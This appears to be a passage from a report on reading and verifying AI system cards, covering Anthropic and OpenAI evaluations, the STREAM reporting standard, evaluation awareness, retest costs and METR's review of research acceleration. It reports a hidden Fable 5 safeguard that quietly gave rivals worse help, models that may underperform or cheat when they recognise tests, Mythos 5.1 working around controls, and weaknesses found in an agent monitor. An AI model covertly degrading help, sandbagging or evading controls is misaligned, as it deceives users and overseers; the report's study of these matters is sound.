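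Anthropic's June card for Fable 5 contained a similar surprise. The company had added safeguards to make the model less useful for building rival frontier models. In the first version of the card, it wrote that users would not be able to see these safeguards, unlike its other new ones. A customer building a rival model could therefore have received deliberately worse help without knowing it.

A commenter on the forum Hacker News quoted this passage 52 minutes after someone posted the link to the card. Two days after publishing the card, Anthropic changed the safeguard so that requests that trigger it go to an older model and users of Anthropic's own apps see a notice. The card's change log lists this change last, below a spelling change from "behaviour" to "behavior". Copies of the card saved on the first day describe the safeguard as it was before the change.

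A reader who wants to quote a system card should check its change log first, because even small corrections can matter. A day after publishing the Mythos Preview card in April, Anthropic removed a quotation from Claude Opus 4.6 that it had misattributed to Mythos Preview.

Sometimes the most important fact isn't in the system card. In the November card for Mythos 5.2, Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached the company's threshold for accelerating AI research, which is roughly a doubling of the pace of progress. Mowshowitz points out that the next day, in an update to its S-1 (the document a company files with the SEC before selling shares to the public), Anthropic announced that it had met this threshold. It explained that it based this conclusion on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The two statements are compatible because the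 threshold covers both observed and expected acceleration, but someone who had read only the system card would have misunderstood the company's position.

Mowshowitz also noticed that METR, an independent evaluator, had tested an early version of Mythos 5.2 that was stronger at AI research than the one Anthropic released. He worked this out by reading the card together with METR's report, which uses a different name for the model.

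These cases are public knowledge because somebody found them. They don't reveal how many similar facts are still sitting unnoticed in other cards.

### What people say about documentation

The largest recent survey is *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* by Smith, Chopra and colleagues (2026). They registered their plan in advance and questioned 400 people in 27 countries between October 2025 and April 2026. The sample was 250 end-users of generative AI, 94 builders (people who develop AI or put it into products) and 56 policymakers, including policy advisers.

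Only 29% of the end-users knew of system cards or had used one, compared with 73% of the builders and 68% of the policymakers. The figures for model cards were slightly higher in all three groups. End-users who knew of system cards rated their usefulness at 69 out of 100, while builders rated it at 80.

Even 29% is probably too high for the general public, because end-users had to use generative AI in their main role to qualify. The researchers recruited the policymakers mostly through their own contacts, and policymakers who know academics working on AI transparency are presumably more likely than most officials to have heard of a system card. The question also combines having heard of a document with having used it, so the 68% could include policymakers who once saw the term in a briefing as well as those who read every card in full.

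When Smith and colleagues asked people to rate the importance of 13 kinds of transparency, nearly all of the kinds scored above 4 out of 5, including documentation. Respondents could rate everything highly, so the survey is more informative where they had to choose. Given a chatbot's answer to a factual question about the Magnetic North Pole, they picked the three features they would find most useful. Some 74% chose an explanation of the answer and 64% chose sources, but only 6% chose a link to public documentation about the system. The share choosing documentation was also 6% when end-users asked about a headache.

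The question for builders is a better test than the one about having a headache, when people understandably don't want a long technical document. Builders had to imagine choosing a model for a customer-service chatbot, which is a decision a system card should help with. Just 12% put documentation in their top three, while 38% chose clear limits on what the model should be used for, 31% chose information about training data and 19% chose evaluation reports. System cards normally cover all of these to some extent. Many builders seem to want particular facts from a card and have much less interest in the card itself.

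Smith and colleagues warn against using their results to justify publishing less, and they are right, because low awareness of a document isn't evidence that its contents are worthless. Another result suggests that many people have never looked, since 97 respondents couldn't say whether the AI tool they used came with public documentation.

Hugging Face's *User Studies*, an older and much smaller study published in 2022 as part of a guidebook on model cards, asked eight people directly about their reading habits. They included two machine-learning engineers, a lawyer and an executive assistant. Participants tended to find an existing short card concise and readable, but most found an interactive version with more information overwhelming. When they ranked the sections they would read first, the one on bias, risks and limitations came second on average.

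Eight people are too few to support that ranking. Hugging Face also reports that the respondents' stated reading order was close to the order in which the survey listed the sections, so they may have been following the list.

### What researchers have observed

There is much less evidence about what people do with AI documentation, and most of it concerns short model cards. The best-known study, *Systematic analysis of 32,111 AI model cards characterizes documentation practice in AI* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024), examined cards on Hugging Face. Developers filled in the section on training most often, and those on limitations, evaluation and environmental impact least often. The researchers then wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, and found that the new cards were moderately associated with higher weekly downloads.

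Downloads reflect what people did rather than what they said they would do, but they don't show that anyone read the card, let alone the section on limitations. A fuller page might attract downloads by making a model look better maintained, or by giving people code they can copy. *Learning From the Best* provides some support for the second explanation, where the documentation features most closely linked to popularity were those that help people understand what a model is, try it, trace it to related work and cite it.

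*Impact Assessment Card* (2025) comes closest to a usability test. It compared a short card describing an AI system's risks and benefits with a full report, and collected 235 responses (65 from developers, 65 from compliance experts and 105 from members of the public). Participants used the documents to decide whether to recommend or reject the system. Developers gave the card 67 and the report 59 on the System Usability Scale, a standard questionnaire scored out of 100, on which 68 is about average. The study did not test system cards or any document close to 200 pages long. Usability scores are also still opinions, although people who have just used a document are better placed to judge it.

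Nobody appears to have published a study that observes people using a system card, though one wouldn't be hard to run. Researchers could give 50 corporate buyers the September Claude card, ask which version of the model Anthropic had tested for biological risk, and record the pages they opened and the time they took. The number who stopped at page 15 would directly measure how hard the answer is to find. Developers could also study visits to their own websites. OpenAI, for example, could measure how far people scroll down the Astra card, which is a web page, but no such figures seem to be public. Without this kind of evidence, claims that nobody reads system cards or that the cards keep the public informed are guesses.

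### The people who do read them

Rival developers have an obvious reason to read system cards, and there is some evidence that they do. Anthropic's cards reprint rivals' published scores, so someone at the company must at least look them up. It is much harder to tell from outside how closely rivals read the safety chapters.

Independent evaluators know some of these documents well because they contributed to them. According to Help Net Security, METR, the UK AI Security Institute and Frontier Design tested the model underlying Mythos 5.2 before the release. Unlike most readers, they had used the model before the card was public.

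Journalists reach far more people but have less time. Help Net Security published its article on Mythos 5.2 the day after the release, and nearly all the figures in it are Anthropic's own. Still, the article includes a finding unfavourable to Anthropic. The new models suspected more often than any other recent Claude model that they were being tested, and Anthropic thinks this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. Most people who learned of this finding probably did so through an article like this one and never opened the card.

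The most thorough public readings come from a few specialist commentators, above all Mowshowitz, who goes through the major cards chapter by chapter, quoting passages and arguing with them. Campsie and colleagues call his analyses "often book-length", though the example they link to, his review of the September Claude card, is about 4,500 words by one aggregator's count. It takes about 20 minutes to read, and Mowshowitz warns that he assumes some familiarity with system cards. He suggests that confused readers ask an AI model.

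Even Mowshowitz admitted that, with 319 pages on Fable 5, at some point you have to say "okay sure" and skip things. He had recently gone through very similar documents for three other Claude models, so he decided to pass quickly over whatever had changed little. He also used an AI model, Opus 4.8, to answer questions about the card, because Fable 5 wouldn't discuss it.

Reading for changes is a sensible way to cover a card a month, and someone who remembers the last five cards will notice things that a newcomer can't. In the Mythos 5.2 card, for instance, Mowshowitz noticed that the model did worse than earlier Anthropic models on some safety measures, though not by enough to worry him. But this way of reading has a weakness that he identifies in Anthropic's own updates on alignment risk. He fears that the company will explain away each small change and keep relying on old arguments after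 they stop being credible. A commentator who concentrates on what is new runs the same risk, because a flaw that everyone missed in one card will look like familiar material in later ones.

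## Working out what a reported result means

A reader who finds a score in a system card still has to work out what it implies about risk. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), a set of questions about troubleshooting laboratory work. Human experts averaged 0.221, so the model scored more than two and a half times as high as they did. A reader who didn't know the expert average might think 0.58 was mediocre, as it would be on a school exam.

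To draw a conclusion about risk from a score, the reader needs to know the human average, and also what the testers asked, how they graded the answers, how hard they tried to get the model to do well, and what result would have changed the developer's conclusion. Lenient grading raises a score, and testers who do too little to draw out the model's abilities lower it. If no score would have changed the developer's conclusion, the score wasn't evidence for that conclusion.

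Alongside the 0.58, Anthropic gives the human average and treats any score that reaches it as notable. It doesn't specify whether the model had to choose one correct answer to each question or all of them, a distinction that had already made a large difference to OpenAI's results on the same test. It refers readers to earlier cards for a detailed description of the test.

### The STREAM standard

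McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, turned this chain into a checklist of 28 criteria, in six categories, for reporting benchmarks on chemical and biological weapons. They work at organisations including METR, the research institute GovAI and SecureBio, which helped create the VCT. They consulted 23 outside experts, some of them at AI companies.

| Category | Criteria | What a reader should be able to learn |
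|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | Which danger the test concerns, which scores would rule it in or out, and what a typical question looks like |
| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | How many questions there were and in what format, who wrote the answer key, who or what graded the answers, and how often graders agreed |
| Model elicitation | 3 | Which version of the model the developer tested, with which safeguards, prompts, tools and computing limits |
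| Model performance | 3 | Average and best scores, the uncertainty in them, and how they change under other conditions |
| Baseline performance | 5 | How well humans did, who they were and how long they had, or why there is no human comparison |
| Results interpretation | 5 | What the developer concluded, what would have overturned the conclusion, what it expects next, how long staff had to consider the results, and whether they disagreed |

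At most 23 criteria can apply to any one test, because some are alternatives (a test with human graders needs different details from one with automated graders). A developer gets half a point for meeting the minimum on a criterion and a full point for meeting all of it. For example, a developer gets half a point for stating what evidence would have significantly changed its conclusion, and a full point if it also states whether it registered this in advance, either publicly or with a credible third party.

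McCaslin and colleagues include sample wording for each criterion. In one sample, an imaginary developer has registered in advance that a score below 60%, the average for science undergraduates, would be strong evidence that the model lacks expert laboratory skills. A higher score would be only weak evidence that the model has those skills. This makes sense because multiple-choice questions are easier than real laboratory work, so a model that fails them would probably fail in the laboratory too, but a model that passes them could still fail there.

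All the information has to be in one document, so a human score that appears only in the benchmark's original paper earns no points. A developer can omit dangerous details without losing points if it shows them to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and publishes that body's statement about them.

STREAM grades only the reporting, so a developer could get full marks for clearly describing a bad test. McCaslin and colleagues warn against using it to judge whether a model is safe. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) argues that developers should describe in more detail whom their tests represent, since a result about a lone novice may not apply to a trained team.

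### Three reports from spring 2025

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), three of STREAM's creators, then used it to grade OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The companies published these reports between April and June 2025, before STREAM existed, so the grades show what developers chose to report and don't measure compliance.

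Two analysts graded most of the tests independently, though only one did the initial grading for the Gemini report. All three authors then discussed each judgement, settled a few disagreements by vote, and sent the results to the companies and invited objections.

They judged each criterion by its best example in any of the reports, and found that developers had fully satisfied eight of the 23 and partly satisfied another eight. No single test came close to that total of 16. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for ProtocolQA, a test about laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions on biological risk. Anthropic's best test met 11 of 23, and Google's met 5 of 19. The companies could have improved their reports a good deal by copying one another. On the VCT, for example, Google gave confidence intervals but no human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic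 gave human scores but no confidence intervals.

No report met the remaining seven criteria. Reed and colleagues single out three of them. No developer printed a sample question, fully described its elicitation, or said what evidence would have overturned its conclusions. They suggest that developers may have worried about helping attackers, giving away commercially valuable methods, or letting test questions leak into training data. They think publishing one question with the dangerous parts blacked out would carry little risk.

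The grades involve judgement, and the graders designed the standard themselves, so a difference of a few points means little. They also picked three of the most detailed reports available, while some other companies had published nothing about their flagship models. The industry as a whole would therefore probably have scored lower.

### One correct answer or all of them

In the o3 report, OpenAI gave the same VCT score, 59%, for o3 and an earlier model, o1, which suggests that o3 was no better at solving virology problems. OpenAI had used a version of the test in which the model picks a single correct option. SecureBio later recommended a harder version in which the model must identify every correct option. In SecureBio's tests with that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

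The single-choice version hid the difference because it gives full marks for partial knowledge. A model that can pick the right option from one familiar fact scores the same as a model that can judge every option correctly. Reed and colleagues suggest that this easier version may have been saturated, with 59% about as high as models of that generation could score. A ceiling that far below 100% is possible if the remaining questions are too hard for both models or have mistakes in the answer key.

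Requiring every correct option, by contrast, magnifies small differences in accuracy. Suppose each question has five options and a model has to judge all five correctly. A model that is right about 81% of individual options would get 0.81^5, or about 35%, of the questions right. One that is right about 85% of options would get 0.85^5, or about 44%. Under these made-up assumptions, an advantage of four percentage points on each option would produce the whole nine-point gap that SecureBio found.

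Format may not be the only reason for the change. OpenAI used an early set of questions that differed slightly from the final one, and SecureBio ran its own tests later, perhaps with different elicitation. Without confidence intervals, readers can't tell how much of the tie was due to chance. But SecureBio tested both models under the same conditions, so its finding that o3 was ahead doesn't depend on OpenAI's numbers.

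OpenAI disclosed that it had used the "single select" version, but in April 2025 even most specialists couldn't have known what that implied, because SecureBio hadn't yet published its recommended method. OpenAI did better with ProtocolQA, explaining that it had replaced the multiple-choice questions with open-ended ones to make the test harder and more realistic.

Anthropic's September card doesn't say which version of the test the model took. The expert average of 0.221 comes from the harder version, so comparing it with the model's 0.58 is fair only if the model took that version too. Anthropic used the harder version for Claude 4 and presumably still does, but a newcomer wouldn't know to ask.

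Anthropic is more open about another change. It updated its version of the VCT to work with newer models' reasoning settings and published results from both versions. Claude Opus 5 scored higher than Mythos 5 on the old version (0.59 to 0.56), and Mythos 5 scored higher on the new one (0.59 to 0.55). Anthropic doesn't regard either difference as meaningful, and the reversal gives readers good reason to agree.

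### A chart with and without human scores

Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro has a chart of six chemical and biological tests on which the model does somewhat better than earlier Gemini models. On its own, the chart looks like ordinary progress. Reed and colleagues redrew it with human expert scores from published papers. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three of the tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. With the expert scores added, the same results put the model at about expert level or above on all six tests.

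The redrawn chart has its own flaw, which Reed and colleagues point out in the caption. The experts took the harder version of the VCT and Gemini took the single-choice version, so comparing their scores makes Gemini look better than it should.

Expert-level scores also don't prove that a model is dangerous. If Gemini had scored well below the experts, Google could have used that to argue that the model lacked dangerous skills. With expert-level scores, Google couldn't make that argument, so readers are left to ask what its reassurance was based on.

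### Stein-Perlman's argument

In a June 2025 post, *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the website AI Lab Watch, argued that this problem appeared throughout the reports of all three leading developers.

Companies use capability tests to support claims that their models aren't too dangerous. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have all published results for this purpose.

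The results often look strong. On three of OpenAI's four biology tests, o3 matched or beat human experts, and on the fourth OpenAI thought scores were approaching the ceiling. In cybersecurity, OpenAI argued that its models couldn't do well enough at professional-level "capture the flag" challenges, which are hacking exercises with a hidden target, even though its Deep Research agent had solved 70% of them.

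The argument depends most on its third premise, that the companies mostly don't explain why such results indicate safety or what results would have changed their minds. Google wrote that Gemini 2.5 Pro "does not yet consistently or completely enable progress through key bottleneck stages", but the results it shared were from six multiple-choice tests. Anthropic repeatedly noted that Claude Sonnet 4 was less capable than Opus 4, but it thought Opus 4 might be dangerous, so both models could have been above the danger threshold.

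Finally, Stein-Perlman argues that weak elicitation makes models look less capable than they are. On part of RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills, Anthropic got a score of 0.21 from one model and 0.24 from its successor. METR had already got 0.51 from the older model, though Anthropic warned that its scores weren't directly comparable with METR's. On one set of cybersecurity tests, other researchers raised a Meta model's score from 5% to 100%.

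Google DeepMind's score on its only AI research test rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72 when the company recalculated it to allow several attempts. Such jumps are unsurprising because a model that solves a task 15% of the time has a 73% chance of solving it at least once in eight independent attempts. Which score is fairer depends on whether the user can tell which attempt worked. This is often easy with code, but someone following eight laboratory protocols might need months to find out.

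From these premises, Stein-Perlman concludes that the reports mostly fail to support the companies' claims. He doesn't conclude that the models were dangerous, and he believes the Meta model did lack dangerous cyber skills, even though Meta's reasoning was wrong. The first three premises are enough to support his conclusion without the fourth. This matters because he admits to cherry-picking the elicitation examples, and says that public information doesn't allow a systematic analysis.

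### How a developer might reply

No developer seems to have answered the post directly, but Anthropic gives a good reply in its September 2026 card. Its automated tests are short and bounded, whereas developing a weapon takes long, open-ended work in which errors compound. Anthropic therefore calls the tests necessary but not sufficient, and also relies on experts who try to use the model for dangerous projects. These experts found that the model rarely had new ideas, was sometimes wrong about scale by a factor of ten or more, and reassured users about real obstacles until they challenged it. A model with these weaknesses could outscore specialists on an exam without being able to replace them.

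This convincingly answers the claim that a high score proves danger. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also supports caution in interpreting tests, but its conclusion that current tests generally can't rule out a given harmful capability is uncomfortable for developers too.

But the reply leaves readers to interpret expert opinions instead of scores. Two of the chemistry experts rated the model's help as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's, while a third gave it 0 out of 4. The biologists' median rating was 2. The experts also used the earlier helpful-only version of the model. Anthropic suspects that this version's weaknesses were somewhat worse than the released model's, and acknowledges that this modestly reduces its confidence. STREAM is little help here because its first version covers benchmarks, not exercises with human experts.

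Readers also can't learn from the reply what would have changed Anthropic's mind. Reed and colleagues accept that developers may have good reasons to weigh all the evidence together instead of following a fixed rule. They propose what seems a fair compromise, in which developers publish in advance an indicative set of results that would signal a higher risk, and can later revise it with an explanation.

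### What has changed since

Developers now concede more about what their models can do. Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as having reached CB-1, its threshold for known chemical and biological weapons, although it finds it hard to be fully confident that the model has. Its case for safety therefore rests on its safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes the company's first general-purpose model with protections for High capability in cybersecurity. Once a developer has made such a concession, readers need evidence that the safeguards work rather than an argument that the model is too weak to be dangerous.

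Stein-Perlman's objection still applies to the thresholds that developers say their models haven't reached. Anthropic's September card has improved on two of the three points that Reed and colleagues single out. Its biology section still has no sample question, but it describes elicitation in much more detail, at least for some tests. In one test, models had to predict how well unfamiliar RNA sequences would perform and then design better ones. Each model got two hours of tool use, a graphics processor, a million tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) and eight attempts. The 57 human participants got no more than two to three hours. Because the card gives the token limit, readers can now object if they think it was too low.

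The card also has a marker of "notable" capability for each automated test. Mythos 5.1 passed the lower of the RNA test's two markers, which is the score that three-quarters of the human participants fell below. It also passed the marker on the other automated test for novel weapons, which involved predicting whether modified virus shells would assemble. Anthropic nonetheless placed the model below CB-2, its threshold for such weapons.

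This is consistent, since Anthropic regards the tests as necessary but not sufficient. The tests could only have helped to rule the capability out, and they didn't, so the conclusion depends on the human reviewers. Anthropic notes that no expert has yet rated a model's help as equal to a world-leading expert's. Such a rating would presumably matter, but Anthropic doesn't specify how many would be needed.

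The change may be deliberate. According to *Section 2*, an online summary of part of the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic's 2026 policy puts less emphasis on thresholds that rule a capability in or out and more on an overall assessment of risk. One result is that the cards increasingly rely on comparisons between models. Anthropic supports its conclusion about Claude Opus 5.5 partly by noting that the model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and shared several of its disqualifying weaknesses. The Mythos 5.1 card makes much the same comparison with Mythos 5. A reader who wants the original argument has to go back through three cards, and modest differences between successive models can add up to a large one.

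An explicit threshold lets readers challenge a developer's judgement. Mowshowitz disputed Anthropic's judgement that Mythos 5.2 had not doubled the pace of its AI research, citing an estimate of 1.88 times with a 95% confidence interval from 1.62 to 2.28. In 32 of 100 repeated fits of the data, the estimate was 2 or more. Someone with no knowledge of AI research can see that these numbers don't rule out a doubling. Readers can't object in the same way about novel weapons, because there is no number to compare with the experts' ratings.

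The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment because the company ran a broader set of tests and worked with a variety of outside testers. Broader testing makes a developer less likely to miss a danger, but each extra result still needs its own explanation.

### Models that recognise tests

A developer could satisfy every STREAM criterion and still leave readers unsure what a result means. If the model knew it was being tested, its score may not show how it behaves in real use, which is what readers want to know.

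Suppose that a model misbehaves in 1% of test scenarios and recognises 90% of the scenarios as tests. If recognition makes no difference, the rate in real use might also be about 1%. If the model behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test, all the misbehaviour came from the other 10% of scenarios, and its rate when it thinks a situation is real is 10%. The 1% could also overstate the rate in real use, because a model may misbehave because it thinks that nothing in a simulation matters. The published 1% is compatible with all three possibilities. A model that recognises a capability test might also underperform on purpose, or cheat by exploiting what it knows about the test.

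Models are fairly good at telling tests from real use when asked. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked whether each was a test. A model's score is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and within each closed-source family the newest model did best.

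These figures are hard to interpret. Scores depended on how the questions were worded, and a set of questions that worked well for one model could lower another's score by up to 0.08. Every model also rated transcripts written by Claude models as more like real use than those written by GPT or Gemini models, so the mix of transcripts affected the results. Li and colleagues correct for both problems, but they measure only whether a model can recognise a test when asked. A model that can do this may not do so unprompted, or act on it.

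Evidence is mixed on whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour, and *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises it. Abdelnabi and Salem found that altering models' awareness of tests changed their safety-relevant behaviour, but the size and direction of the change varied between models. Knecht and colleagues found that adding statements of awareness to open-weight models' written reasoning, or removing them, had at most small effects on the models' answers. In the June 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model said it suspected it was being tested much more often than earlier models did, with only modest effects on its behaviour so far. Two months later, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) listed as a limitation that such awareness may be more common than the company believes.

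*The Evaluation Differential* (2026) argues that developers should narrow their safety claims once they have evidence that a model behaves differently in tests than in ordinary use. In its example, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, trained models not to scheme, or secretly pursue goals of their own. The training reduced covert behaviour but also made the models more aware of their situation, so some of the improvement may have come from models noticing that they were being tested. The developer could still claim that the model behaves well under test conditions, but would need further evidence to claim the same for ordinary use.

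STREAM has no criterion for any of this. Developers could report how often a model seemed to recognise each test and whether its behaviour changed when it did. That would narrow the possible explanations, though models can recognise a test without mentioning it.

### Gaps that expertise can't fill

Enough expertise would resolve only some of these difficulties. One way to tell which is to ask whether a specialist with unlimited time could work out the missing information from public sources.

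Outsiders could work out what the Gemini chart meant from public sources, because Reed and colleagues found the human scores in published papers. The virology scores for o3 and o1 are a similar case. Once SecureBio had published its method, a specialist could work out why a tie on the single-choice version meant so little. An intermediary could do this kind of interpretation once for everyone.

Anthropic reported Claude 4's results on "Bioweapons knowledge questions", a private set of 33 questions, without giving an example, so readers couldn't tell whether the model had to recall facts or plan the steps of an attack. Even a virologist could do little better than other readers, since Anthropic had withheld the questions. In the same report, Anthropic described Opus 4's results on three simulated computer networks only as "generally higher" than those of a model that had passed two of the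 three. Stein-Perlman could infer that the results must have been high, but this is only an estimate because Anthropic withheld the score.

The September 2026 card has a similar gap. Anthropic writes that its internal measures of research speed don't show a sustained doubling caused by AI, but it redacted many of those measures from the public version of its August Risk Report. Outsiders with more expertise could better judge whether the claim is plausible, but they still wouldn't know what the redacted measures showed.

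When a developer doesn't say what result would have changed its mind, readers can't easily tell whether staff agreed on a standard and kept it private or never agreed on one. GPT-4.1's missing safety results are just as hard to classify. The developer could settle this question for its next model by registering a standard in advance.

STREAM treats these gaps alike, which is reasonable for grading a document because the reader lacks the information either way. But the remedies differ. A skilled intermediary can explain an obscure test format, while only the developer can release a private question or arrange for an independent body to examine it. Non-specialists will often struggle to tell which remedy they need, because a passage that omits something essential can look much like one that is too technical for them.

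## Checking whether a published claim is true

A reader can check some claims in a system card in minutes using only the card, but checking others would take months of work inside the company. The table orders five claims from the system cards for Claude models by what a reader would need to check them.

| What a checker needs | Claim | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| The document alone | Mythos 5.2 has not doubled the pace of Anthropic's AI research | See whether the error range around Anthropic's estimate excludes a doubling |
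| The public model | Fable 5 passes certain requests about building rival models to an older model, and Anthropic's apps show a notice | Make such a request and look for the notice |
| The developer's prompts and code | The September model's score on Humanity's Last Exam | Rerun the exam with the same prompts, tools and blocked websites |
| Private access to a model | Biology scores from a version of Mythos 5.1 trained without the usual refusals | Test that version, which Anthropic doesn't sell |
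| Internal records and staff | Mythos 5.1 worked around controls in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions | Inspect Anthropic's logs and its method of classifying them |

A reader who has only the card can check whether a conclusion follows from the numbers, as Mowshowitz did with the research speed-up, but can't check whether the numbers are right.

With the public model, it is much easier to show that something happens than that it is rare. One bad response proves that a model sometimes misbehaves. But an outsider would need about 30,000 completions without misbehaviour to support the claim in the last row with the usual 95% confidence, because a model that misbehaved in exactly 0.01% of completions would still have a 5% chance of showing no misbehaviour in that many. The tasks would also have to resemble the work that Anthropic's own staff give the model, which outsiders can't see.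 For anyone Anthropic gives access to its logs, reading them would be quicker and better.

Developers can make their claims easier to check. Fable 5's safeguard against building rival models was originally invisible. After Anthropic added a notice, anyone with an account could find out whether they had triggered it. Publishing prompts and settings also makes benchmark scores easier to check, but in 2025 none of the three leading developers fully described how it had elicited its results on chemical and biological tests.

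### What it costs to rerun a test

The most useful public prices come from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), where a Princeton team runs AI agents through standard tests. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (April 2026) puts HAL's cost of running nine models through nine benchmarks at about $40,000 for 21,730 task attempts, or $1.84 each. An independent reproduction cost $46,000. Hugging Face also lists prices for single tests.

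| Test | What one evaluation involves | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | One agent fixing 50 software issues | $4 to $1,600 |
| GAIA | One agent doing general assistant tasks | $7.80 to $2,829 |
| MLE-Bench | One agent entering 75 machine-learning competitions | about $5,500 |
| PaperBench | One agent replicating 20 research papers | about $9,500 |
| HAL | Nine models on nine benchmarks | about $40,000 |
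| HAL, eight times over | The same, with repeats to measure reliability | about $320,000 |

The ranges are wide because the price depends on the model, on how much text it may generate and on its scaffold, the software that gives it tools and runs it step by step. Paying more doesn't reliably produce a better score. On GAIA, one agent scored 28.5% for $2,828 and another scored 57.6% for $1,686.

The last row matters because a single run can easily mislead. Suppose a model succeeds on 60% of the attempts in a 50-task test. Chance can move the score of one run by up to 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 50), or about 14 percentage points, in either direction, so a checker's score of 50% is very weak evidence against a reported 60%. Averaging eight runs cuts the margin to about 5 points but costs eight times as much. Checking one agent's PaperBench score with eight runs costs more than $75,000.

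Older benchmarks, in which a model only answers questions, take much less computing to check. Researchers have cut the computing needed for one large collection by a factor of 100 to 200 while keeping nearly the same ranking of models. The best comparable reduction for agents is a factor of 2 to 3.5. These reductions may be less helpful than they sound, because a shortened test can rank models correctly without confirming a particular published score.

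These prices are also for older models. According to Princeton University's *HAL* website, the team has paused adding new models to focus on reliability, so readers can't use the leaderboard to check the cards from autumn 2026. Rerunning a flawed test also reproduces its flaws. On the original version of one customer-service benchmark, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks.

The main expense of checks inside a company is staff time. According to METR's *Updates* page, one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Few university groups or newsrooms could afford this kind of work. METR can because donors committed about $71 million to it in the six months to August 2026.

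### The 2025 retest of o3

The best-known retest of a headline result involved o3, a model OpenAI has since replaced. In December 2024, OpenAI demonstrated o3 and reported a score of about 25% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. It released o3 the following April, and Epoch AI, the research institute behind FrontierMath, tested the public version and got about 10%. The headline of one news report, *OpenAI’s o3 claimed 25%, independent test says “try 10”* (Gülen, 2025), suggests how people took the result.

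The 15-percentage-point gap between OpenAI's score and Epoch's is too large to be due to chance. According to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower*, Epoch contrasted a November 2024 set of 180 problems with a February 2025 set of 290. If OpenAI used the smaller set and Epoch the larger, the scores correspond to about 45 and 29 correct answers, and the standard error of the difference would be under 4 percentage points.

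But the two organisations had tested different versions of the model on different sets of problems. The ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested a prerelease version of o3 on its own benchmark, said the public version was a different model, tuned for chat and products. It also said every version on sale used less computing power than the one it had tested. Wenda Zhou, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, said OpenAI had optimised the public version for speed and real-world use.

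Both scores could therefore be correct. Epoch's retest usefully showed that customers shouldn't expect 25% from the o3 they could buy, but it didn't show that OpenAI had misreported its December result. To test that, Epoch would have needed private access to the December version and would have had to run it on the same problems with the same computing power.

Epoch wasn't fully independent of OpenAI either. In *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, Epoch AI explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems from it, and admitted that it had not been clear enough about the relationship. Crouse reports in *OpenAI’s o3* that OpenAI also owns the content of the test. Still, Epoch published a score that embarrassed its funder, which counts in Epoch's favour.

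A low retest score can also result from the tester's scaffold or grading errors. The HAL team found that Claude Opus 4.5 did much better on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research, in Anthropic's coding tool than in HAL's scaffold. Some of the improvement came from correcting grading errors. If Anthropic had published the higher score first, HAL's original result might have seemed to refute it.

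### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Outsiders can't rerun a company's research to measure how fast it is going. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that its models had not reached its threshold of roughly doubling the pace of AI research. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (short for recursive self-improvement), explains that Anthropic then invited METR to examine the claim.

METR published the results on November 5. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff for eleven weeks, ending on October 29, and included about fifteen interviews with Anthropic employees. The staff time adds up to roughly half a year of one person's work. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing data. METR's *Independent Assessment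 of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes the internal data METR saw, including training metrics, computing budgets, benchmark scores for unreleased models and Anthropic's own forecasts.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was very uncertain, and would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times the old rate. The main measurement was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. The index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

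Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable ways of analysing the index gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It gave very little weight to informal Slack polls in which Anthropic staff estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast.

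Outsiders would have found it hard to reach the same answer using only public information. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had given an acceleration of 1.7 times, and METR's figure was higher because it included newer, unreleased models. Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that one could argue from public models alone that progress had jumped once, with the first Mythos model, and had otherwise continued at its old rate. Someone who accurately retested every Claude model on sale could therefore still have missed the acceleration.

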